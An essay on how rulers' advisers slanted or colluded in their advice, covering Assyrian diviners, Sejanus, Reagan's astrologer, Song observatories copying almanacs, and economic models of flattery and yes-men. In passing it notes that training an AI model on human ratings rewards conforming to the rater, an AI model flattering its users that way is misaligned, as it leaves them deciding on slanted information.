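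The court also had to choose the man who would die, and it usually chose someone of no importance. After an eclipse in the winter of 671–670 BC, however, the substitute was Damqi, the son of a leading temple official in the Babylonian city of Akkad. Mar-Issar, Esarhaddon's agent in Babylonia, reported that Damqi had died in the king's place and been properly buried, and that the event had alarmed the local people. Some historians suspect that Damqi was chosen to intimidate the Babylonian elite. Mar-Issar's letter is not enough to tell whether they are right, but a powerful man could have used the ritual to have an enemy killed.

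A Babylonian chronicle preserves an older story in which the ritual went wrong. King Erra-imitti of Isin put a gardener named Enlil-bani on the throne as his substitute, then died in the palace while sipping hot broth, and the gardener stayed king. Enlil-bani certainly reigned, in the nineteenth century BC, but the story of how he became king is probably legend.

At Rome, control of access made a guard commander almost as powerful as the emperor. Sejanus, Macro's predecessor, encouraged Tiberius to live away from the capital. According to the historian Tacitus, Sejanus hoped to decide who saw the emperor and, since soldiers carried the mail, to largely control his letters too. Tiberius left Rome in AD 26 and settled on the island of Capri.

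Astrologers said that the stars under which Tiberius left Rome ruled out his return. Many people took this to mean that he would soon die, and lost their lives for saying so. Tiberius never entered Rome again, as the astrologers had forecast, but he lived for eleven more years.

Sejanus, the guard commander, fell in AD 31. According to the Jewish historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia wrote to warn him of a plot, and a slave she trusted carried the letter past Sejanus's men. Tiberius made Sejanus consul, an honour that removed him from the emperor's side, and then denounced him in a letter to the senate. The emperor was frightened enough to keep ships ready for his escape and to watch from a cliff for signals from the mainland.

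Roman writers may exaggerate how far Sejanus controlled Tiberius, who had his own reasons to dislike Rome and became crueller after Sejanus died. One ancient biographer concluded that Sejanus gave Tiberius opportunities for cruelty more than he prompted it. Because Sejanus controlled what Tiberius heard, he could direct the emperor's existing suspicion at victims he chose.

The best-documented modern case is that of Joan Quigley, a San Francisco astrologer who influenced President Ronald Reagan's schedule. After a gunman wounded Reagan in March 1981, his wife Nancy began asking Quigley which days were dangerous for him. Quigley gave her the dates by telephone, and Nancy Reagan passed them to the president's staff. Donald Regan, White House chief of staff from 1985 to 1987, revealed the arrangement in his memoir *For the Record* (1988). He wrote that Quigley had cleared virtually every major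 move the Reagans made while he was chief of staff, and that he kept a calendar on his desk with good days in green, bad days in red and doubtful ones in yellow.

Quigley claimed still more in her book *What Does Joan Say?* (1990). She said she had chosen the times of press conferences, speeches and Air Force One departures, and had softened the Reagans' view of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Nancy Reagan, in *My Turn* (1989), admitted that astrology had affected the schedule but denied that it had affected policy. The president denied that it had influenced any of his policies or decisions.

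None of these witnesses was neutral. Regan had lost his job after a quarrel with Nancy Reagan, Quigley had a reputation to promote, and the Reagans were embarrassed. But Regan, Quigley and Nancy Reagan all agree that Quigley influenced the timing of the president's engagements, so that claim is fairly secure. The evidence that she influenced relations with the Soviet Union is mainly her own account.

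Timing can matter to policy, however. In early 1987 the president was under pressure to answer questions about the Iran–Contra affair, in which his officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Regan wanted him to appear in public. He complained that Nancy Reagan held her husband back, partly because of the astrologer's list of bad days. She was also worried about her husband's recovery from surgery, and we cannot tell how much each reason mattered. She was plainly trying to protect him. But the public had an interest in hearing from him, and did not know that an astrologer was influencing when he would speak.

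### What made capture possible

The greatest advantage for anyone trying to control a ruler was sole access to him. Sejanus lost much of his power once a letter reached Tiberius without passing through him. Quigley did not need to speak to the president, because one person he trusted carried her dates to the men who kept his diary, and they had no other astrologer to consult even if they had wanted one. Kepler asked for help in keeping astrology away from Rudolf altogether, because other people could also tell the emperor about the stars.

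The ruler also had to be unable to check the advice, though not always because he lacked the knowledge. Tiberius had tested astrologers before he trusted Thrasyllus, and Cassius Dio says in *Roman History, 57.15.7* that he practised divination daily and became proficient. His skill didn't help with a forecast of ten more years of life, which he could test only by waiting. Emperor Cheng's case was different because almost any trained observer could have checked the observation he was given. Mars is bright and easy to see without instruments, so he could have sent two or three people who owed nothing to Ben Li to look at the sky. There is no sign that he asked for a second observation before he sent the edict.

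Secrecy kept the other two conditions in place. The Spartans obeyed the Pythia because they did not know who was paying her, much as the user of an AI model may not know who wrote its system prompt. Delphi punished Cobon and Perialla only after their fraud became known, when Demaratus had already lost his throne. Regan kept quiet about Quigley while he worked in the White House and described her role in print the year after he was forced out.

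## Why do powerful people get worse advice?

Powerful people can reward agreement and punish dissent, so their advisers have more reason than most to slant what they report, even if nobody bribes or threatens them. In a few simple economic models, a ruler loses information even when he knows that his adviser slants reports, and an honest adviser may slant them too. The best evidence on real leaders is a survey of American chief executives, which links flattery to overconfidence and to sticking with failing strategies. It is less clear that power itself is the cause.

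### What a flattering forecast costs

Suppose a king is considering a campaign that has an even chance of success. His adviser has a private signal, perhaps from spies, that is right 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such campaigns, 50 would succeed, and the adviser would get a good signal before 40 of those and a bad one before 10. The other 50 would fail, and he would get a bad signal before 40 and a good one before 10.

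An honest adviser says "favourable" only after the 50 good signals. Of those campaigns 40 would succeed, so hearing the word should raise the king's estimate of success from 50 to 80 per cent. An adviser who wants to please the king might also say "favourable" after half of his bad signals. That adds 25 campaigns, of which 5 would succeed. The king then hears "favourable" before 75 campaigns, of which 45, or 60 per cent, would succeed. "Unfavourable" should still lower his estimate to 20 per cent, because the adviser says it only when his signal is bad.

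| Share of bad signals reported as "favourable" | Times the king hears "favourable" | Chance of success after "favourable" | Chance of success after "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80% | 20% |
| A quarter | about 63 | 68% | 20% |
| Half | 75 | 60% | 20% |
| Three quarters | about 88 | 54% | 20% |
| All | 100 | 50% | he never hears it |

If the king trusts an adviser who reports half of the bad signals as favourable, he launches 75 campaigns instead of 50, winning 5 more and losing 20 more. If he knows about the shading and attacks only when the chance of success is at least 70 per cent, he never attacks. He avoids the defeats, but he also gives up the 40 victories that honest advice would have brought him, because he cannot tell which favourable reports are true.

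Bad news is less credible when someone gains from a false alarm. Assyrian healers and lamenters got work from bad omens, so a king had some reason to discount their warnings.

### Advisers who want a different decision

An adviser may care more about getting a particular decision than about pleasing the ruler. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed how much such an adviser can credibly tell the ruler.

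Suppose a king has 10,000 soldiers and must decide how many to send to a frontier. Any number from none to all of them is equally likely to be needed, and only his general knows how many are. The king wants to send exactly that number, and the general always wants to send 1,000 more. Both mind one large error more than several small ones.

The general cannot credibly report an exact number, because he would add 1,000 if the king believed him. The king knows this and would subtract 1,000, so the general would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. But the general can credibly give a vague report, and the most useful one is whether the need is below or above 3,000. The king sends 1,500, the middle of the lower range, if he hears "below", and 6,500 if he hears "above". When the need is exactly 3,000, the general would like 4,000, which is equally far from both. He therefore prefers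 1,500 when the need is smaller and 6,500 when it is larger, so he never gains by lying.

Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) shows that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the general's bias. Here the ranges are 3,000 and 7,000 men wide, so the king learns more from a low figure, which the general would rather not give. If the general wanted only 500 extra men, he could use three ranges. If he wanted 2,500 or more, the king could learn nothing from his report.

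With a bias of 1,000, the king's typical error is about 1,750 men, compared with about 2,900 without advice. The general suffers too, and would be better off if he could commit to reporting exact numbers. He would then always get 1,000 fewer men than he wanted, but he would avoid the much larger misses.

In the model, the king knows what the general wants and draws every inference correctly. Real rulers may do worse. In Cassius Dio's account, Tiberius did not know his astrologer wanted to save the accused, so he had no reason to discount the forecast of ten more years. A ruler in the model can also ignore his adviser completely, which leaves the adviser no reason to say anything meaningful. In a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) note that economists have applied the model to credit ratings, stock reports and central bank announcements.

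Even an adviser who agrees with the ruler about which project is best may recommend another. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), the adviser ranks the projects as the ruler does but does not care what the ruler gives up by approving one. For example, an engineer may know that a canal would be best for both him and the king, but expect the king to refuse it and accept a harbour. He recommends the harbour because he would rather build something than nothing.

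### Advisers whom the ruler judges by agreement

A ruler often cannot find out whether advice was right, even afterwards, but he can compare it with his own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that judging subordinates by this comparison can be a sensible way to make them work, but that it also encourages them to agree with their superior.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who wants to estimate some quantity, such as the size of an enemy army. He has a rough estimate, and a subordinate can get a better one by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the subordinate only for coming close to the boss's estimate. This encourages work, because a scout who has counted the enemy's tents will usually come closer than one who hasn't. But the scout can also spend his effort on finding out what the boss thinks. If he counts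 10,000 men and has heard the boss say 6,000, he gains by reporting a lower number than he believes.

If the boss paid a flat wage instead, the scout would have no reason to slant the report toward the boss's opinion, but also less reason to go out and gather information. Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay in order to get honest reports, and that the desire to conform tends to concentrate decisions at the top. Training an AI model on human ratings creates a similar incentive to conform.

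Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can get a subordinate both to work hard and to tell the truth. Such a contract may help in a company, where courts can enforce it, but it would have helped an Assyrian scholar much less, because the king could end their arrangement whenever he liked.

A simpler remedy is for the boss to keep his opinion to himself until he has heard the report. Overcoming Bias suggests that bosses often announce their views first because they want to display dominance, or because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. A king has no superior, so only the first explanation fits him easily. He may also reveal his view by accident, as Esarhaddon did when he asked about a solar eclipse so many times that Balasi could tell what he feared.

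### Honest advisers with a reputation to protect

An adviser who wants exactly what the ruler wants may still slant their advice. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, mentions a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. If she said what she thought about Cuba, officials might suspect that she was soft and discount her later advice on other subjects. The more she cares about those later decisions, the more reason she has to hide her opinion on Cuba.

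In Morris's model the ruler consults the same adviser twice. She may be honest, or she may be biased and always want him to go ahead. By the second consultation she has no future influence to protect, so an honest adviser reports her signal and a biased one always says "favourable". If λ is the probability that she is honest and γ is the accuracy of her signal, then

chance of success after "favourable" = (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

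With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the result is 60 per cent, the same as for the flatterer who shaded half of his bad signals. The results match because the ruler hears "favourable" equally often in both cases, and on equally weak grounds.

In the first consultation he also learns about the adviser. Suppose he thinks she is 50 per cent likely to be honest, and expects an honest adviser to tell the truth. If she says "favourable" and the campaign fails, his estimate drops to about 17 per cent. If the campaign succeeds, it still drops, to about 44 per cent, because a biased adviser always says "favourable" and so is right about every campaign that succeeds. If she says "unfavourable", he becomes certain that she is honest, whatever happens.

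An honest adviser who cares enough about her future influence will therefore say "unfavourable" even after a good signal. The ruler can work this out, so he learns less from her bad news. In the extreme case, he learns nothing from any of her reports.

Bel-ushezib, the scholar who accused Kalbu of hiding omens, urged Esarhaddon to reject anyone who reported only the most favourable ones. By Morris's reasoning, this policy would have discouraged flatterers but also given honest scholars a reason to look for bad omens. It might still have helped Esarhaddon overall, because concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps a ruler identify them. Morris shows that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm.

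### Rulers who choose loyalty over ability

An insecure ruler may also have good reason to choose less able advisers. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin consider the danger that a chief minister, or vizier, will join a plot. An able vizier can tell a strong plotter from a weak one, which makes him useful to the ruler but also helps him decide when a plot is worth joining.

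Suppose three plots in ten would succeed if the vizier joined them. He gains 100 from joining a successful plot, loses 100 from joining a failed one, and gets nothing for staying loyal. A dull vizier who can't tell the plots apart would lose 40 on average by joining one, so he never does. A vizier who can tell them apart joins the three that will succeed. The ruler is safer with the dull vizier, even though a dull vizier is a worse judge of the ruler's enemies.

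Money and threats only partly solve the problem. A ruler may break his promise to reward the vizier, and he can punish treason only if he survives it. The model predicts that weak and vulnerable rulers will give up the most competence for loyalty. Their viziers can give bad advice even when they honestly report everything they know, because they know little. Sonin himself called the work a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but not precise forecasts (*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, The Moscow Times, 2013).

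In a later model, Egorov and Sonin added repression. A ruler who represses his opponents is less likely to fall but has more to lose if he does, so he cares even more about loyalty. He then makes worse decisions, and better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop him. Egorov and Sonin's examples include the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced collectivisation and rapid industrialisation that began in China in 1958.

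Jack Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies because such armies can often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to defend the ruler against an uprising. He thinks this matters more than the danger of a coup, which is the usual explanation. Competent armies become loyal when the rebels are radical enough to threaten the whole elite. If the same is true of civilian advisers, a ruler has most to fear from those who could easily find work with his successor.

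Bad information reached China's leaders during the Great Leap Forward. Officials claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, which the government later reduced to 200 million. The state went on taking grain from the countryside as if there were plenty, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), by James Kai-sing Kung and Shuo Chen, found that provinces run by alternate members of the party's Central Committee, one step below full membership, handed over more grain than those run by full members. Kung and Chen attribute the difference to ambition, because promotion to full membership brought much greater status and privileges. Mao's power over careers mattered, but it did the most harm where provincial leaders most wanted promotion.

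Luis Martínez, in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), compared many countries' official growth figures with satellite measurements of their brightness at night. The more authoritarian a government was, the more growth it reported for the same increase in light. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent, which would turn a true 4 per cent into 5.4. But these figures are for the public, and a dictator who ordered the exaggeration may know the true ones, so the study is better evidence of false reporting than of misinformed rulers.

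### Chief executives and their flatterers

The most detailed study of flattery at the top of companies is Park, Westphal and Stern's *Set up for a Fall* (2011). In January 2001 they sent surveys to the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies, chosen at random from those with sales above $100 million. The final sample was 451 chief executives who had held their posts for at least a year and stayed for at least three more. Another 3,135 managers and directors who dealt with them also answered surveys.

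The managers and directors reported that, in the past year, they had slightly exaggerated when praising the chief executive's insight an average of 3.6 times, and had agreed on strategy without completely sharing the chief executive's opinion an average of 3.3 times. The chief executives' own counts of the compliments they received matched closely. Some of this flattery was literally true. One manager praised a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period, but didn't mention that conditions were improving across the industry.

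Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing each chief executive's self-ratings for judgement and leadership with the ratings that the managers and directors gave. They then tracked each company's strategy for two years through its product range, debt and spending on items such as advertising, research and equipment.

Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident (a correlation of 0.24) and changed strategy less (−0.29). These links are modest, since flattery alone accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in overconfidence and 8 per cent in strategic change. Overconfident chief executives were especially slow to change when their companies were doing badly, and companies that changed less went on to perform worse.

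Flattery may eventually harm the chief executive too. Park and colleagues estimate that at companies with weak results, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery raises the likelihood of dismissal by 64 per cent, so a 10 per cent risk would rise to about 16 per cent. This figure is less secure than the correlations because it depends on a chain of four effects, in which flattery leads to overconfidence, then to an unchanged strategy, then to poor results and finally to dismissal.

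Flattered chief executives reported hearing bad news as often as the others did. Kalbu's pact, by contrast, worked by keeping bad omens from Sennacherib. The chief executives apparently knew the facts, but flattery made them too confident in their own strategy to act on the facts. However, Park and colleagues measured how often bad news arrived, so a gently worded warning counted as much as a blunt one.

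Chief executives may not notice when they are being flattered. Earlier experiments, which Park and colleagues review, found that people readily recognise flattery of others but are slower to suspect it when they are the target. Praise in the press mattered less. Its link with unchanged strategy disappeared once the analysis accounted for flattery from colleagues, perhaps because chief executives respect other executives more than journalists.

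### Is power itself the cause?

Perhaps boards promote confident people, who then attract praise and stick to their plans. Park and colleagues had data on earlier overconfidence for 313 of the chief executives, and their main results held when they controlled for it. The results also held when they controlled for narcissism. These checks make this explanation less likely, but the study was observational, so an unmeasured trait could still explain part of the pattern.

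Experiments can separate the effects of power from those of personality, because researchers decide who gets the power. Kelly See and colleagues ran two such experiments for *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011). People made to feel more powerful became more confident and gave less weight to advice, and in one experiment their final judgements were less accurate. This is good evidence that power makes people worse at using advice. It doesn't show whether power makes the advice itself worse, and feeling powerful during a brief experiment is very different from running an empire.

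Leaders' choice of whom to ask can also make the problem worse. McDonald and Westphal (2003) proposed that poor results lead chief executives to seek more advice from friends and people like themselves, and less from acquaintances and people unlike them. In Park and colleagues' data, chief executives who consulted people outside their circle of friends changed strategy more.

Subordinates' career incentives are a more serious rival explanation, because they exist at every rank. Any supervisor who judges subordinates subjectively can end up with Prendergast's yes men. In Prendergast and Topel's *Favoritism in Organizations*, firms respond to favouritism by making pay depend less on performance, attaching wages to jobs and allocating rewards by bureaucratic rules. Such rules would protect a clerk who disagrees with his supervisor, much as formal appointments seem to have protected Assyrian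 governors. A ruler's favourites have less protection, because nobody above him can make him follow the rules.

Few of the potential flatterers in the survey were the chief executive's subordinates. Most were directors or managers at other companies, whom the chief executive could not dismiss, so fear of the boss does not explain most of the flattery. They flattered more when the chief executive had much higher social status than they did, which Park and colleagues measured by factors such as board seats, elite education and membership of exclusive clubs. High-status executives can recommend people for board seats, and Westphal and Stern had earlier found that flattery helped to win those recommendations. Power therefore seems to attract flattery at least partly because powerful people have favours to give, so a ruler who promised never to punish honest advice would still have plenty of flatterers.

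A group can also deceive itself without flattery. In Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013), people find it painful to expect a bad future, so they ignore or forget warnings. If their colleagues' denial makes that future worse, the truth becomes even harder to face and the denial spreads. A court that faced ruin if a war went badly might come to believe its own good news. An adviser's private papers could distinguish this from flattery, because a flatterer would express doubts there that a self-deceived adviser wouldn't have.

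## Could rulers detect a false forecast?

Rulers could sometimes catch a false report about something other people could also see, such as a planet or an eclipse, but they rarely caught a false account of what it meant. A ruler could check his advisers in three ways, though advisers found ways around all of them. He could put the same question to several advisers and keep them apart, ask a question whose answer he already knew, or keep a record of forecasts and compare it with events.

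### Sennacherib's separated diviners

King Sargon II of Assyria died in battle in 705 BC, and nobody recovered his body. In an Assyrian text now called "The Sin of Sargon", his son Sennacherib tries to find out what Sargon had done to deserve this. *The Sin of Sargon and Sennacherib's Last Will* (Tadmor, Parpola and Landsberger, 1989) edits and translates the text, and a blog post, *the early iron age revival of state v* (Benchgrass, 2018), reproduces the translation.

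Sennacherib, who narrates, divides his diviners into several groups that cannot approach or speak to one another. He has them read sheep entrails to ask the gods whether Sargon died because he had honoured the gods of Assyria too far above those of Babylonia. All the groups give the same answer, apparently yes, but the tablet is damaged and the editors had to supply the words of the answer. The word "unanimously" survives, as does much of a later passage in which Sennacherib tells his son to divide the diviners in the same way.

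The advice to the son is more detailed. One group should perform the sacrifice and inspect the organs, and a separate group should then study the same organs and report to the king. This would expose a diviner who invented a mark on the liver, but not an unlucky choice of sheep, because both groups would examine the same animal. Repeating the reading on a second animal, as in the query that Starr edited, guarded against an unlucky choice, but the same diviners could repeat a lie.

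Sennacherib's diviners could guess what he wanted to hear even though he kept the groups apart, because his question named the sin he suspected. Each group only had to say yes. He could have tested for this by asking one group whether Sargon had honoured the gods of *Babylonia* too much. If that group had also said yes, he would have learned that his diviners agreed with whatever he suggested.

Sennacherib may never have done this. In *Ancient Knowledge Networks*, Robson describes the text as propaganda from the reign of his son Esarhaddon, and thinks its author may have attributed Esarhaddon's dependence on diviners to his father. Esarhaddon was rebuilding Babylon, which Sennacherib had destroyed, so a unanimous verdict in favour of Babylonia's gods suited him. The story is therefore weak evidence of what Sennacherib did, but much better evidence that someone at the Assyrian court understood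 why advisers should not confer before they answer.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a king asks two advisers a yes-or-no question with even odds, and each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, both say yes in 64 per cent of the cases where yes is correct (0.8 × 0.8) and in 4 per cent of the cases where it is wrong (0.2 × 0.2). When both say yes,

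chance that yes is correct = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94 per cent.

If the second adviser copies the first, the king has only one opinion, and the chance stays at 80 per cent. The table gives the results for 1,000 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". In the last row, the advisers work separately, but each reports half of his "no" findings as "yes" because he knows the king would prefer that answer.

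| How the two advisers work | Both say yes, correctly | Both say yes, wrongly | Chance that yes is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently and honestly | 320 | 20 | 94% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| The second always copies the first | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Independently, but both shade towards yes | 405 | 180 | 69% |

A king learns less from two advisers who separately flatter him and agree than from one honest adviser. A panel also cannot create skill that its members lack. Diviners who read sheep's livers would be right about half the time on such questions, and if two of them agreed, the chance that they were right would still be 50 per cent.

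Too much agreement among advisers can be a warning sign. Two independent advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time will disagree on about a third of questions, and the chance that they agree ten times in a row is about 2 per cent. A king whose advisers never disagreed on hard questions had good reason to ask whether they were talking to each other. He could expect long runs of agreement on easy questions.

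### Two observatories in one capital

China's Song dynasty, which ruled from 960 to 1279, had two observatories report on the sky every night. In addition to the existing Directorate of Astronomy, it set up an observatory inside the palace with its own water clock, viewing platform and bronze instrument for measuring the positions of stars. The palace observatory had to deliver its report on omens, clouds and stars before the palace gates opened in the morning. The Directorate's report arrived after they opened, and officials compared the two to guard against false reports.

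The astronomer and statesman Shen Kuo took charge of the Directorate in 1072 and found that the two staffs were secretly agreeing on their reports in advance. He described the fraud in a notebook he wrote in retirement, *夢溪筆談, Volume 07-10* (Project Gutenberg edition, 2005), known in English as *Brush Talks from Dream Brook*. The practice was so old that people inside and outside the court knew about it and thought nothing of it. The staffs copied the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets from an almanac without looking at the sky, and drew their salaries. Six men lost their posts when Shen exposed them, but he wrote that the abuse soon resumed.

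The court checked whether the two observatories' reports matched, so their staffs made sure that they did. The locked gates could not stop them from agreeing on a report the day before. Even without an agreement, two staffs who copied the same almanac would have reported the same planetary positions. And an astronomer who saw something unexpected, such as a comet, had a reason not to report it unless he knew that the other observatory would.

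To get a better record, Shen planned to have the positions of the Moon and planets recorded every dusk, midnight and dawn for five years. He thought this would yield about three years of usable observations after losses to cloud and daylight. The astronomers came from families that had long held these posts, and by his account none of them understood calendar calculation. They resented Wei Pu, the gifted commoner he had brought in to reform the calendar, and repeatedly took legal action against him. They failed to remove Wei, but nobody finished the record.

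*Shen Kua* (2008), in the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, also reports the six dismissals and the obstruction. It probably relies on Shen's own writings and, if so, adds little evidence for his account. Shen had a motive to blame his staff for an unfinished reform, although he admitted that his own crackdown had failed.

### Rivals as a check

The Assyrian kings had an informal check on their scholars, who watched one another for mistakes. In about 669 BC, a man whose name is unknown told Esarhaddon that Venus was visible. The astrologer Nabu-ahhe-eriba called him "a vile man, an ignoramus, a cheat", and another scholar, Balasi, wrote that the man did not know the difference between Mercury and Venus. Archaeology's *Ancient Academia* (2020) quotes both letters.

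This kind of rivalry was useful because the king could have anyone who knew the sky check the claim. But he couldn't treat the insults as proof, because Nabu-ahhe-eriba and Balasi both belonged to the inner circle at court and stood to gain if a competitor was disgraced, whether or not he had made a mistake. They may also have talked to each other before they wrote.

Rival advisers could also collude. If Bel-ushezib told the truth, the scholars in Kalbu's pact kept to it even though they competed for the king's favour. A scholar who broke the pact might have gained a rival's post, but he would also have had to tell an angry king the news that everyone else was withholding.

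Distance made such a pact harder to organise. When clouds hid an eclipse from the capital, the king could write to scholars in other cities, where the sky might have been clear. But Archaeology also reports that scholars in different cities often worked together. Marduk-shapik-zeri, a Babylonian astrologer who had lost the king's favour, tried to regain it by mentioning his links to "twenty competent scholars". If the king had then consulted several of the twenty, he might have mistaken a shared opinion for independent confirmation.

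### Croesus tests the oracles

The most famous known-answer test appears in Herodotus's *Histories* (1.46–53). Croesus, who ruled Lydia in what is now western Turkey in the mid-sixth century BC, was worried about Persia's growing power. Before he asked an oracle about war, he wanted to know which oracles were reliable. He sent messengers to seven, including Delphi, and told them to wait until the hundredth day after they left and then ask what the king was doing at that moment.

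On the day, Croesus cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze pot with a bronze lid. He had picked something nobody would guess, and his messengers could not give it away because they did not know it. The priestess at Delphi answered in verse that she could smell a tortoise cooking with lamb, with bronze below and above. Croesus decided that Delphi was genuine. He also accepted the oracle of the hero Amphiaraus, although Herodotus did not know what it had answered.

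Croesus sent both oracles rich gifts and asked whether he should attack Persia. Both replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and Cyrus of Persia captured his capital and his kingdom. When Croesus complained, Delphi answered that he should have asked which empire the god meant.

The test failed Croesus because it measured knowledge of the present, and he needed to know how a war would end. Someone with a very fast spy could have found out what was cooking in another country and passed the test without being able to forecast anything.

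The second answer was also too vague to be wrong. If the war was bound to destroy either Lydia or Persia, the prediction would come true whoever won, so it gave Croesus no information about his chances. The agreement between the two oracles didn't help, because both answers were consistent with his defeat. He could have asked a question with only one reading, such as whether he would still be king of Lydia in five years. He did ask Delphi whether his reign would be long, and the oracle told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes. He assumed this would never happen. Delphi later explained that the mule was Cyrus, whose parents came from different peoples.

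Croesus's test of the oracles is probably legend. Herodotus wrote about a century later and said that nobody recorded the other oracles' answers, so we can't compare them with Delphi's. Delphi also had good reason to spread a story in which it passed an impossible test and was then right about the war too.

### Nebuchadnezzar and Tiberius

In the second chapter of the Book of Daniel, King Nebuchadnezzar of Babylon has a troubling dream and summons his magicians and sages. They ask him to describe the dream so that they can interpret it. He refuses and demands that they tell him the dream as well, because then he will know they can interpret it. He suspects them of agreeing to tell him lies until circumstances change. The sages protest that no king has ever asked such a thing, and he orders the death of every wise man in Babylon.

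Daniel, a Jewish exile, learns King Nebuchadnezzar's dream in a vision and saves the court's wise men from execution. In the dream, a stone smashed a statue that had a golden head, a silver chest, a bronze belly, iron legs and feet of iron mixed with clay. Daniel explains that the golden head is Nebuchadnezzar and that lesser kingdoms will follow his.

Nebuchadnezzar's demand that his interpreters describe his dream before explaining it was a good way to expose those who could make any dream mean anything, provided he remembered it. In the King James Bible he says "The thing is gone from me", which some readers have taken to mean that he had forgotten the dream, although most modern translators take it to mean that his decision was firm. Even if he remembered the dream perfectly, he could test only Daniel's account of it. He could not test the interpretation, which concerned kingdoms that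 would rise after his death, and which Daniel began by telling him that his own kingdom was the finest. The story is a legend, which scholars generally think reached its present form in the second century BC, some four hundred years after Nebuchadnezzar.

The Roman historian Tacitus describes how Tiberius tested astrologers on Rhodes before he became emperor (*Annals* 6.21). Tiberius consulted them privately at his house above a cliff, and a strong, illiterate freedman led each one there along the rocks. If Tiberius suspected a fraud, the freedman threw the astrologer into the sea on the way back.

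Thrasyllus, the astrologer who would later promise Tiberius ten more years of life, came by the same path and predicted that Tiberius would rule. Tiberius then asked whether Thrasyllus had worked out his own horoscope and what that day held for him. Thrasyllus measured the positions of the stars, hesitated, grew frightened and cried out that a dangerous and perhaps fatal moment was close. Tiberius embraced him, promised him safety and from then on treated his words as oracles.

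Tiberius could check the answer because he knew whether he meant to have Thrasyllus killed. But Thrasyllus could have worked it out without the stars. He had just walked along a cliff behind a strong servant to tell a suspicious prince secrets about the imperial succession, and he may have heard that other astrologers had not come back. He could pass the test by reading Tiberius, a skill that a flatterer also needs. If Cassius Dio's account of the ten years is true, the trust Thrasyllus gained by passing later let him mislead the emperor.

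The three ancient accounts of the test differ. In Suetonius's version, Thrasyllus saves himself by announcing that an approaching ship brings good news, just as Tiberius has decided to push him into the sea. The murdered astrologers left no accounts. The story seems to be a legend that grew up around a real friendship.

A ruler would have learned more from a test that resembled the decision he faced. He could have described the armies, supplies and terrain of an old campaign without naming it, and asked his adviser who had won. An adviser who did well on twenty such questions would at least have shown that he understood wars.

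### Checking eclipses against the sky

Chinese astronomers could test their methods repeatedly because eclipses recur. The first evidence that anyone in China could predict solar eclipses dates from the late second century AD, according to Morgan (2019), in *Don't Listen to the Sceptics*. In about 226 the court of Wei, a state in northern China, debated which of several methods of calculation to adopt, and judged them by five eclipses observed between 221 and 223.

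One of the five eclipses occurred on 5 August 221, at about 14:00. A method called Supernal Icon had put it at 17:10, over three hours late, and its competitor, Yellow Inception, had put it at 19:10, over five hours late. With an extra correction, Supernal Icon gave 14:00. A method could get one eclipse right by luck, but it was much less likely to get all five right, and no explanation afterwards could change when an eclipse had happened.

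An eclipse that failed to appear caused more trouble, though astronomers did not always blame the calculation. Morgan quotes the historian Shigeru Nakayama's observation that people often blamed such failures on irregularity in the heavens, which they believed ritual could partly influence. On this view, a missing eclipse could even count in the ruler's favour.

Shen describes how a man named Li exploited this idea in the 1040s. Li was a mechanic who had won a place in an imperial prince's household with a wooden figure that caught rats and killed them with an iron rod. When the court astronomers predicted a lunar eclipse for early evening, Li said he could avert it. The prince let him try, and no eclipse appeared. Astonished, the prince reported the feat to the throne.

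Under questioning, Li admitted that he had averted nothing. He understood calendar calculation and had found an error in the official method, from which he worked out that the eclipse would not be visible in the murk near the horizon. His status was too low for anyone to listen to him, so he had pretended to work magic. The court sent him to the Directorate to have his claim tested. He and its head recalculated the eclipses and increased a margin in the official method by two hundredths of a day, about 29 minutes. Li became a student at the Directorate.

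In 1068 a predicted solar eclipse failed to appear, and the court demoted the calendar officials. A new calculation removed the 29-minute correction, but it then got the eclipse of the 1040s wrong again. Each repair fitted one failure without explaining it. In 1072 Wei Pu traced the errors to the old method's use of the Sun's average speed. The Sun appears to move faster at some times of year than at others, so no fixed correction could work for every eclipse. Because the failures were on record, the astronomers had to keep looking until somebody understood the problem.

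According to a later story, Li Chunfeng, a seventh-century astronomer at China's Tang court, staked his life on his prediction of an eclipse. Emperor Taizong offered to let him say goodbye to his family, Li replied that it was still early, and the eclipse began exactly as he had predicted. Morgan shows that this cannot have happened as told. Only one eclipse was visible from the capital between Li's appointment as chief astronomer in 648 and Taizong's death in 649, and the emperor was about 100 kilometres away at the time.

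### Why the meaning escaped

Better prediction did not end the use of eclipses as omens. The historian Sima Qian argued in about 100 BC that eclipses recurred regularly and so were not warnings. But Li Chunfeng, who could calculate them well, later defended the omens. He compared an eclipse to an east wind that spills the wine on a dinner table but not the grease. In the same way, he argued, a virtuous ruler would come through an eclipse unharmed, while a tyrant would bring disaster on himself.

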